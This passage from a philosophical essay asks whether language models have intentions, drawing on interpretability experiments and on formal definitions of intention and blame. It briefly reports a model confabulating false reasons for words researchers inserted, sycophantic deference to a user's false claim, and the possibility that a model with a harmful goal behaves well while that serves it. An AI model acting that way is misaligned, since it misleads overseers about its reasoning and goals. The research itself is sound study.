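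A randomly drawn word can also create a commitment that shapes later words. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a model that has produced the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then draws "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a person with this odd belief would write. Nothing committed the model to this claim before the draw, but the word is now in the text and affects what follows. People sometimes acquire commitments this way too, as when the passenger takes the 9.15 because of a coin toss and then arranges her morning around it.

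The simplest test is to set the temperature to zero, so that the same network given the same text always writes the same answer. If random sampling were the only thing preventing a model from having intentions, an operator could give it intentions by changing this one setting. Keshet doesn't think this would work, and he includes this way of choosing words in his argument.

Andreas took his examples from a version of GPT-3 that always picked the most probable word. In one, a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died then says that she always made it for them in childhood. In another, a physicist predicts that a bowling ball and a leaf will fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt says that the observer has never seen the demonstration, the observer expects the ball to land first. The grilled-cheese passage reads as if nobody in particular wrote it, but in the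 physics passages the model seems to keep track of what different people believe. Because no word was drawn at random, the grilled-cheese contradiction shows that incoherence has causes other than chance. The model is old, so these examples don't show how often current models contradict themselves.

### Draws during training

Keshet also states that sampling plays no part in training. He is right about next-word training, since the loss depends only on the probabilities, although Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the model as sampling an output at that stage. The model also predicts each word from the original writer's earlier words, not its own. Keshet concludes that it learns without generating text independently or correcting itself.

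That does not hold for most finished chatbots, because reinforcement learning trains them on responses they sampled themselves. If a chatbot in training never sampled a reply that quotes the airline's page, the raters would have no such reply to reward. Sampling provides the trials in trial-and-error learning, and Butlin's account of goals requires a history of such learning.

Keshet could give up the statement and keep his conclusion, because learning by trial and error is not the same as taking an act as one's own. Butlin's Atari program also learned by trial and error. But the correction weakens Keshet's claim that training teaches models only the regularities of language. It also weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that if models have implicit intentions at all, they intend to predict the missing token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat human feedback as another way of marking the correct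 continuation, but a high rating for a reply the model has just generated does not measure how well the model predicted an existing text.

### Probabilities and reasons

Keshet describes how language models operate as "fully characterized" by probabilistic mappings from input to output. Even if that is true, it may not rule out reasons. Someone with complete knowledge of the passenger's brain could give a complete neural description of her walk to the platform, and she would still be walking there to catch her train.

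In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald apply this reasoning to models. They explore interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's. For interpretationists, an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is good if it makes accurate predictions, covers many situations and is easy to use. Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire to fall" fails because we have no independent way to tell when the apple has that desire. Explaining a person's behavior by her desire for coffee works better because we can predict that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow.

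In their example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. The weights and the training text explain these sentences, but they are far easier to predict if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a historian of France. This even works for some errors. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it contradicted itself every time it was asked more about Lu, the explanation from belief would fail, and if it did so about everything, interpretationists would say that it had no beliefs.

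So the fact that a model computes probabilities does not show whether it has reasons. The weather model also computes probabilities, and we learn nothing new by saying it has reasons. Keshet's side can add that people seem to know their own intentions without inferring them from behaviour, so the comparison with neurons starts from a case where we already accept that intentions exist. We would need separate evidence to conclude that language models have them too.

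### What a model's states are about

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein offer such evidence that a model's states represent the world. They argue that these states meet the conditions set by the leading theories of representation: the states carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. Their argument relies largely on experiments that examine or alter the networks' internal states.

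They also reply to the objection that a model trained only on text cannot connect words with things. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. A state can therefore be about something without direct contact with it. Cats have led people to write about cats, and that writing has shaped the states of text-only models. Many newer models also take in images.

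Keshet would not accept that this is intrinsic intentionality, since he requires the content to mean something to the system itself. But he takes no position on what, physically or otherwise, makes a state meaningful to its owner, so it is hard to say what evidence could show that a network has or lacks such states. His premise may be true, but the facts he gives about training and architecture establish it only if one already agrees with Searle that such processes cannot produce meaning.

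Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about intentions, which require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. They call the question of whether models have intentions "genuinely open". As evidence that they do, they cite coding agents, which divide a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails. But users set these agents' goals, and each session starts with no memory of the last. Training, the operator's instructions and the user's prompt also influence the agent all at once, with no clear order of priority.

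They see the models' sensitivity to rewording as potentially the most serious threat, because it makes a single goal behind the behaviour hard to find. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess in one doesn't share the goal of the agent writing a poem in another. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the different answers, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. This reply needs independent support, because otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

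### New names and meaningless words

Lederman and Mahowald find a different kind of evidence in names that a model makes up. They first defend the view that language models resemble photocopiers. A copied page about Shakespeare refers to him because the author's original did. They argue that even a new sentence from a model can inherit its meaning this way, since its words come from meaningful text and training on intelligible text leads to intelligible output.

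Invented names are harder to explain without intention. When asked to pick a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the task required a name that no earlier text had used for him. On a standard theory, a person can introduce a name only by intending to refer to something with it.

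Perhaps a human's intention, rather than the model's, gives the output its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it comes from the people who rated the model's responses, because they expect models trained without such ratings to manage the task well enough too. Nor need it come from the model's makers, who might have built an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are, or from a prompter, since a random process might have produced the prompt. They consider the reader the most promising candidate. But if a reader's understanding were enough, the words "Shakespeare was born in 1564" would be meaningful even if wind had happened to trace them in the sand. Cappelen and Dever avoid this result by asking what a reader could come to know from the words. Lederman and Mahowald answer with a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and reliably comes before rain. Listeners can learn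 about the weather from the croak, but the frog has not used an English word.

They conclude that new names provide some evidence of intentions, in the interpretationists' undemanding sense. But they have some sympathy for the response that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, holding that everything a language model writes is meaningless. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing she sees the animal. It is a cricket bat, and everyone else thinks she means that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must help determine its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack such intentions, even implicit ones that a speaker could not put into words. Model outputs have only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. On this view, if the chatbot that answered Moffatt was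 a language model, it told him nothing about bereavement fares. He read a rule into a string of characters, as a walker might read a sentence into an ant's trail, but he lost the same amount of money whether or not the characters meant anything.

Lederman and Mahowald start from words that seem meaningful and find support for intentions, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason in the opposite direction, from the absence of intentions to the absence of meaning. Their argument therefore depends heavily on showing that models lack intentions, and one of their reasons is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, for the animal and for the sports equipment, so nothing in the model could determine which is meant. But the vector is the same only at the start of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network then updates it using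 the surrounding words, so "bat" in a passage about caves can end up with very different numbers from "bat" in a cricket report.

Their deeper argument is that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations. The same seems true of patterns of firing neurons, so they need to explain what fixes the interpretation in a brain and why nothing similar could fix it in a network.

In their recent survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious sceptical position, finding no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. They discuss Attah's proposal that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, which he explains as "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". The range of words a model could produce would then count in favour of intention rather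 than against it. Freire and colleagues question whether a wide range of outputs is enough, and they are right to, because a die has six possible results but no intentions.

Freire and colleagues based their verdict on a narrative review, not a systematic count of studies. It also depends on how they read Dennett. They treat his approach as a useful way to predict what systems do that implies nothing about what those systems are really like, whereas interpretationists think a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

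### The model, its character and the deployed system

People who ask whether "the chatbot" intended something may mean the model, the character or the deployed system. The model is the network with its trained weights. The character is the speaker that the model's text portrays, such as a helpful airline assistant. The deployed system includes the model, the program that samples the words, the operator's instructions, the tools and any stored notes.

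Andreas used a small experiment to distinguish a language model from the authors it imitates. He invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One believed a certain set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed all of them, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements, each by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without identifying the authors. When he sampled new articles from the model, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. The model as a whole had no consistent opinions, and Andreas says it was clearly not an agent with something to communicate. But it had learned to write as particular authors. When he set its internal state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

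Representing an aim is different from having it. A crime novelist has to keep track of a murderer's plan without planning a murder. Evidence that a model represents a writer's aims is therefore primarily evidence about the character the model is portraying. Andreas also reports a test in which researchers asked models questions that people on the internet often get wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Since truthfulness varied with the prompt while the weights stayed the same, the intention to tell the truth seems to belong to the professor rather than the model.

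The comparison with a novelist is imperfect, because a novelist also has aims of her own, such as finishing the book. A model may have no aim behind its characters, or it may have one, such as the wish to please that Goldstein and Levinstein consider. Freire and colleagues favour describing a model's dialogue as role-play, as Shanahan and others suggest. On this view, a sentence such as "I want to help you" belongs to the character being played, and readers should not take it as the model's report on itself.

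In the week-long refund task, if anything has a commitment in Bratman's sense, it is the whole deployed system of model, notes and tools rather than the model alone. Monday's plan is stored in a file of notes, while the model's weights stay the same all week and may serve thousands of unrelated conversations. If staff deleted the notes on Wednesday, the same model would continue without the plan, whereas a different model given the notes might finish the job.

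Keshet objects that language models have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disavow an output. The encyclopedia experiment supports this objection, which is strong against the model alone but weaker against a system that can read its notes from days earlier, find a refund that conflicts with the plan and reverse it. Even that system might be following its notes as a temporary clerk follows a stranger's list, with no stake in the result. The notes would look the same either way, so researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to tell the difference.

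## Do language models contain anything that works like an intention?

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with a human brain. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has used the results of such experiments to look for states inside language models that work like intentions. He explains his reasoning in *Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. The interview is based on the paper "Intention-like representations in language models?", which was still under review at the time.

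Williams leaves aside what intending feels like and asks what intentions do. He takes five marks from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Bratman for the last two:

- Directive function: an intention to pay a claim has the job of getting the claim paid, whereas a belief that the claim is paid has the job of matching the records.
- Reach into the future: people intend to snap their fingers now, and they also intend to retire in thirty years.
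- Abstraction: someone can intend to find a well-paid job without having any particular job in mind.
- Commitment: an intention settles what a person will do and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: an intention prompts a search for means and rules out conflicting plans.

He does not offer these marks as a definition. A state can have only some of them, or have them to a degree, so he expects a mixed result rather than a yes or no. He applies them to two kinds of state that other researchers had already found.

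### A vector for "give the opposite"

A language model given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will probably continue with "down", as a person would, even though nobody has told it to give opposites and its weights don't change. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for what carries the task from the examples to the answer.

They began with a crude test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They recorded its layer 12 activations, the numbers the network computes at that layer as it runs, at the end of many antonym prompts and averaged them. Then they gave the model a new word with no examples and added the average to its activations at the same layer. The model produced the correct opposite 24.3% of the time.

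For a cleaner signal they turned to attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-J has 448 of them. The researchers averaged each head's output over intact prompts. They then matched every example word with a random answer, which hides the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer became more likely, that head was carrying information about the task. The effect of a head $a$ on a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ is

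$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y$, and $\bar a$ is the head's average output. To take invented figures, if the replacement raises the probability of "down" from 0.10 to 0.35, the head's effect is 0.25. The researchers averaged these effects over prompts and tasks, kept the ten strongest heads, and added together those heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms. The same heads yield a different vector for translating into French and another for naming capitals.

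The table shows average accuracy on six such tasks when the researchers added the matching vector about a third of the way through the network.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, scrambled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), scrambled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

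Todd and colleagues counted only words that the model got right when given ten proper examples, so these figures measure only how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. In a sentence that called for a synonym, the vector still raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, so it can override the context. The vector has much less effect when added in the late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers a procedure in later layers rather than simply making certain words more likely.

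### A rhyme chosen in advance

The other candidate comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In 2025 its researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude may have chosen each word as it went and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it may have had the last word ready and written towards it.

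To find out, the researchers built a simplified version of the network by replacing some of its parts with cross-layer transcoders, which imitate those parts but keep far fewer units active at once. These units are called features, and people can often tell what one responds to or causes. An output feature makes a particular output more likely. According to Williams, an output feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. It made "rabbit" more likely as the seventh word and also influenced the six words before it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, "rabbit" became an unlikely ending.

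A feature in a simplified copy is only indirect evidence about the original network, so it helps that other studies have found similar effects. In *What's the Plan?* (Maar et al., 2026), adding a vector at the end of one line changed the rhyme of the next, for instance to "-ight", along with the words leading up to it. This worked in models with as few as 1 billion weights. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026, preprint) reports the same planning site in two small open models. But only transcoders revealed the site, and six other ways of examining the activations missed it, so the case for planned rhymes would be weaker if it rested on transcoders alone.

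*What's the plan?* divides planning ahead for a word into two steps. In forward planning, the model forms an early state that encodes something about a later word. In backward planning, it uses that state to generate text. Only the two together look like an intention, because a state that encoded the later word without affecting the text would be just a forecast. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* offers evidence mainly of the forward step. Its experiments used simple classifiers, known as probes, trained to read a model's activations before it began to answer. The probes could predict the length of the answer, the choice of character in a story and the option the model would pick at the end of a multiple-choice question. This evidence covers a whole response rather than one line of verse, but it does not show that the model uses the encoded information to steer what it writes.

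### How the candidates score

The table summarizes how each candidate does, mostly following Williams's own assessment.

| Mark | Function vectors | Planned rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Yes, if causing the behaviour is enough | Yes, if causing the behaviour is enough |
| Reach into the future | Short | Short, though it spans a line of verse |
| Abstraction | Good: one vector covers any pair of opposites | Good: features can stand for a rhyme as well as a word |
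| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Planning | Todd and colleagues did not test for it | Good: the planned word shapes the words before it |

According to a summary by the philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, Williams finds evidence that both kinds of state can concern content at least ten tokens ahead. An intention to retire looks much further ahead than that, and he leaves open how far ahead these states might look. On planning, he points to what looks like reasoning from ends to means. A feature for producing a rhyme with "it" activates features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it", each of which would complete the rhyme.

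The entries for directive function depend on what "function" means. In the weaker sense, a state's function is whatever it helps to bring about, and both candidates meet the criterion. In the stronger sense, which applies to the frog's fly detector, a state's function is the effect that led selection or learning to preserve it.

For the stronger sense, it matters whether training ever rewarded a model for its own outputs. Suppose a base model is trained on a couplet about a rabbit. A state that anticipates "rabbit" lowers the loss by helping the model predict a line that a poet has already written. If people later sample poems from the model, the same state will steer what it writes, but training didn't preserve the state for that reason. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own couplets, so a "rabbit" state that it preserved would exist because of its effect on what the model wrote.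 Williams therefore thinks some language models may have states with a directive function in the strong sense, while others have states that merely cause behaviour. GPT-J was a base model, so its antonym vector probably just causes behaviour, however well it works.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that philosophers can explain what a model's internal states represent without appealing to functions that depend on the model's history. Williams has also begun to question whether anyone needs to know a system's history to say what it represents. If directive function does not depend on history either, the antonym vector could have a directive function however GPT-J was trained, but philosophers would need another way to tell a state's function from its side effects.

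Williams adds the complication that a chatbot processes the user's whole prompt before it writes anything. If the antonym vector becomes active while the model is still processing a list of opposites, it may only be describing a pattern in the text. The same vector could then direct what the model writes next.

Commitment is the criterion that both candidates meet least well. When the "rabbit" feature became active, so did features for "habit" and "grab it", and all of them influenced the second line and its last word. A person can want both to eat the cake and to lose weight, but forming an intention is supposed to settle which to pursue. In Claude, the competing options seem to stay active while the line is being written. Williams illustrates this with a model that ends the poem with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another rhyme in the rest. He thinks the design of these networks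 may be the cause, because they always have many features active together and leaning towards one option is good enough for producing text. He also allows that researchers may yet find a state that settles the choice.

Random sampling is only part of the problem, because a fixed output is not enough for commitment. At a temperature of zero, the couplet would end the same way every time, but the rival features would still be active and still influencing the words in between.

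Jacopin reports that small models decide early, that particular attention heads sustain the decision, and that no later layer corrects it. Such a decision is stable, but nothing in the network can correct it, so it meets only half of Bratman's account of commitment, which resists reconsideration while remaining open to good reasons. A passenger who has settled on the 9.00 train changes her plan if the railway cancels it, and she is no less committed than someone who keeps waiting at the platform.

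Williams calls the overall result "mixed" in his abstract, which is on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*. He is bolder about art in a separate paper, where he and his colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for authoring an artwork and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

### Rival answers and a useless key

The rhyme and antonym experiments concern small pieces of text. Two studies from 2026 each examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of models that reason towards a decision.

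In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 prompts that contradicted what the models had learned. A typical prompt falsely stated that George Auriol worked in London, rather than Paris, and then asked where he worked. The models wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. The researchers treated the internal representations of "Paris" and "London" as competing beliefs and the final answer as the action.

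To measure each belief's strength, the researchers copied an activation from the model's reasoning into a new prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that activation. They repeated this across layers and positions, then subtracted the share of activations containing the false answer from the share containing the correct one. A positive difference means the correct answer appeared more often.

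| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post or similar | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, credited to an encyclopedia or similar | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The balance therefore depended on what the prompt claimed and on who was supposed to have claimed it. To test whether the balance also affected the decision, the researchers took an activation that encoded the losing answer and added it repeatedly during the reasoning. This moved the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction of the push, compared with about half by chance. The result is good evidence that these states influence the decision, but weaker evidence that they determine it,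 because the percentages don't measure how often the final answer changed.

In the other study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole maze in view. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on the look of particular layouts.

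In one kind of maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. This resembles Anscombe's test for the man at the pump, because an agent that wants the key only to open the door should ignore it once the door is gone. The model mostly did, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. So the model can treat the key as a means, but its goal does not fully explain why it goes for keys, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games and stories it learned from.

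Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. They recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, as well as plans several moves long, and the model's moves broadly fitted the map. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations held more information about the layout and the longer plan, while afterwards they held more about the next move. This shift could be a distant intention giving way to an immediate one, or the model could be working out a new plan at every step and never keeping one. The probes cannot distinguish between these readings because they show what information is present, not whether the model carries it forward.

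The mazes were also short, with runs in the door-and-key tests lasting at most 30 moves, and the model could see the whole maze, so it never had to remember anything. The researchers chose this design partly because language-model agents, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a maze and often retraced their steps. They might have done so because they failed to keep to a plan or because they lost track of their surroundings. Similarly, if the refund model cleared a week of claims, that would not show that it had kept to a plan, since a system that planned afresh every hour might also clear them.

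### Words that the model did not choose

Keshet holds that an agent must be able to take an act as its own. An experiment in Anthropic's 2025 study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes close to testing this. The researchers showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they inserted a random word, such as "bread", as though Claude had written it. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually replied that the word was an accident.

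Claude could have concluded that it didn't intend the word "bread" just by reading the text, because the word had nothing to do with the sentence. So the researchers repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to Claude's activations before the word appeared. Claude now tended to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude denied intending the word significantly less often when the researchers added the vector at the right layers. Adding the vector after the word, while Claude was processing the question, had no similar effect.

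The visible text was the same with and without the vector, so someone reading it could not have predicted the difference in Claude's answers. Claude must have drawn partly on its internal state from before the word appeared. This partly meets Anscombe's requirement that agents know what they are doing without observing themselves, and it counts against the view that a model can only reconstruct its aims from the transcript. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and many of the others showed it more weakly.

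Taking an act as one's own involves more than this. The study suggests that the model may simply check whether a word matches what it had been about to predict. In people, the likelihood of an act doesn't settle whether they accept it as their own. A clerk who always types "teh" for "the" will disown the error although everyone expected it, and she will stand by an angry letter that was quite unlike her. The experiment doesn't show that Claude endorses the words it accepts, or that it would regard some of them as failures by its own standards. When the researchers made Claude accept a word they had chosen, it gave a false explanation of why the word was there, although it could partly tell whether the word fitted its earlier state.

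Claude's reports about its own states are unreliable in other ways too. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude that they might insert a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in only about 20% of trials. It did not claim to notice anything in 100 trials without an insertion, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

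Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found a similarly limited ability. They gave models labelled examples and asked them to classify the strength of their own internal answers as low, medium or high. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gemma was right 39% to 48% of the time. Llama was right 46% to 54% of the time on factual questions, but only 34% to 35% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. When the researchers strengthened the false answer inside Gemma without changing the text of a factual question, Gemma rated that answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%.

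### Neighbouring states of mind

All this work matches internal states to items on a list. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that quite different mental states can match the same items. One of their examples is believing something versus accepting it, a distinction Bratman also discussed. A defence lawyer may accept for the trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says and has to fit with the rest of her case, as a belief would. To tell the two apart, we would have to see whether she talks the same way over dinner, or when something other than the verdict is at stake. A probe trained on activations from one kind of task doesn't provide that comparison.

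In the experiments on rival answers, when Gemma was prompted to trust its own knowledge, the correct and false answers were almost equally strong, with a balance of −0.01. When it was prompted to treat the user as authoritative, the balance fell to −0.49. An instruction about whom to defer to is not evidence about where George Auriol worked, so it shouldn't change beliefs about him. The state behind the answer looks more like acceptance, or even like getting ready to say "London", which would be closer to an intention than to a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by how they guide behaviour, a definition broad enough to include all three.

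Friedman and Duede apply the same reasoning to Williams's verdict on commitment. People often carry out one plan while keeping another in reserve, and the reserve plan can affect how they carry out the first. A passenger heading for the 9.00 train may choose a station where she could also catch a bus, and still be committed to the train. If the "habit" feature stays active while Claude writes towards "rabbit", it might be a reserve plan, in which case Williams would be wrong to count it against commitment.

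Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour and varying the conditions widely: the system's training and instructions, the kind of request, the tools, and how much of the earlier conversation remains available. They follow an example from neuroscience. Researchers had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain only after watching the fish hunt and learning that prey produce much narrower signals. Friedman and Duede think research on the inside of models supplies part of the answer, but a smaller part than its advocates suppose.

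An advocate can reply that behaviour has the same weakness. Arghal and colleagues point out that a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a model with a harmful goal may behave well as long as that serves it. In the "bread" experiment, the conversation up to Claude's reply was identical in both conditions, and only the intervention inside the network revealed what the reply depended on. Advocates can also vary the setting while they intervene, as Todd and colleagues did to some extent when they moved the antonym vector from word lists into ordinary sentences. But that was a modest range of settings, and Friedman and Duede are right that nobody could distinguish belief from acceptance with a single type of prompt.

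The Plan B objection is easier to answer, because a reserve plan and an unsettled choice lead to different predictions. Someone with a reserve plan has already ranked her options, and she turns to the second when something blocks the first. If Claude sometimes ends the couplet with "habit" when nothing has made "rabbit" unsuitable, it had not ranked them in that way. Researchers have few natural ways to block the first option in a couplet, but many in a week of refund claims. They could run the refund model repeatedly from the same plan, break the payment system in half the runs, and track the state that encodes the plan in all of them. A committed system would turn to its fallback mainly in the runs with the fault and return to the original plan after the repair. A system that was only leaning towards the plan would also move away from it in runs without the fault.

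## Can intention and blame be defined precisely enough to compute?

A researcher can break the payment system and watch what the refund model does next without looking inside its network. Several computer scientists have based definitions of intention on experiments of this kind. They ask whether an agent would still have acted if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway. Anscombe asked much the same question about the man at the pump, but anyone who turns it into a formula must also state the alternatives, probabilities and values they assume.

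### If it had been going to happen anyway

Suppose the refund model finds a claim with no receipt and can print a letter asking the customer for one. A causal model of this is a set of variables joined by equations. One variable records whether the letter goes out, another whether the receipt arrives, and a third whether the office printer makes a noise. In the equations, the printer makes a noise whenever the letter goes out, and the receipt arrives if the letter goes out and the customer answers letters. Whether she answers letters is a background condition that the equations don't explain, and the agent gives it a probability, here 0.9. To work out what would happen if the receipt were certain to arrive, we delete its equation, set its variable to "arrives" and solve the remaining equations again. Researchers call this an intervention.

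Suppose the agent values the letter at −2, the receipt at 10 and the noise at 0, in arbitrary units.

| What we guarantee | Send the letter | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0 |
| The receipt arrives | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 |
| The printer makes a noise | 7 | 0 |

Normally, sending the letter scores 7 and doing nothing scores 0. Once we guarantee the receipt, doing nothing scores 10 and sending the letter scores 8, so the refund model sent the letter to get the receipt. Guaranteeing the noise changes nothing, so the noise was only a side effect, even though the refund model predicted it.

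Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their definition on this comparison. In simplified notation, an agent intends to affect a set of outcomes $O$ by doing $a$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}[u(a',\, O = o_a)].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every situation the agent considers possible, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The utility $u$ measures how much the agent values the result. The reference set $REF(a)$ contains the alternatives $a'$ with which we compare the act, and $O = o_a$ means that the outcomes take the values they would have taken if the agent had done $a$. In the example, fixing the outcomes this way lowers the score for doing nothing from 10 to 9, because one customer in ten ignores letters and her receipt would still be missing. The left side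 is 7, so the verdict is the same.

People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose the letter is certain to bring two documents, each worth 5, and sending it scores 8. If we guarantee one document, doing nothing scores only 5 and the refund model still sends the letter, so neither document passes the test alone. If we guarantee both, doing nothing scores 10, which is better than sending the letter. Under the definition, the agent therefore intended to affect every outcome in a smallest set whose guarantee would remove the reason to act. The set must be as small as possible so that it excludes the printer's noise.

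A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular result only if it considers that result possible and prefers it to the other possible results. They admit that this sounds strange when the result is very unlikely. A person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but we would not normally say that she intends to. Their definition has no minimum probability that would separate intending from hoping.

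Searching for the smallest set can also take a long time, since twenty outcomes can be combined into more than a million sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suspect that the general problem is intractable, but an agent usually cares about only a few outcomes, so the search is usually feasible.

### A number for blame

Their degree of blameworthiness compares what the agent did with what it could have done instead. For an act $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a harm $\varphi$, it is

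$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \cdot \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much more likely the harm was with $a$ than with $a'$, or zero if it was no more likely. The costs of the two acts, $c(a)$ and $c(a')$, can include effort, danger and distress. $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger $N$ makes a high cost less of an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

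Suppose the refund model can reject a doubtful claim itself or pass it to an employee. If it rejects the claim, there is a 0.30 probability that a bereaved customer wrongly loses her money. If an employee checks the claim, the probability is 0.05, so $\delta$ is 0.25. Rejecting costs 1 and checking costs 5. With $N = 10$, the degree of blameworthiness is

$$0.25 \times \frac{10 - 4}{10} = 0.15.$$

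The extra cost of the check lowers the degree of blame from 0.25 to 0.15. With $N = 100$ it would be 0.24, and with $N = 6$ about 0.08. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect $N$ to vary with the situation but give no rule for setting it, so whoever picks $N$ decides how much the cost of avoiding harm reduces blame.

The degree of blameworthiness also depends on whose probabilities are used. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe that a drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had, so that the calculation accounts for culpable ignorance. If the refund model estimates that both options are equally safe, its degree of blameworthiness is zero by its own probabilities and 0.15 by the correct ones. But while the doctor had a duty to read the warnings, it is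 harder to say what a model should have estimated without asking what its developers should have trained it on.

This formula does not include intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one gets the highest possible degree of blameworthiness for that one death, even though he meant only to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that a full judgement of moral responsibility combines the degree of blameworthiness with causation and intention, but they do not say how.

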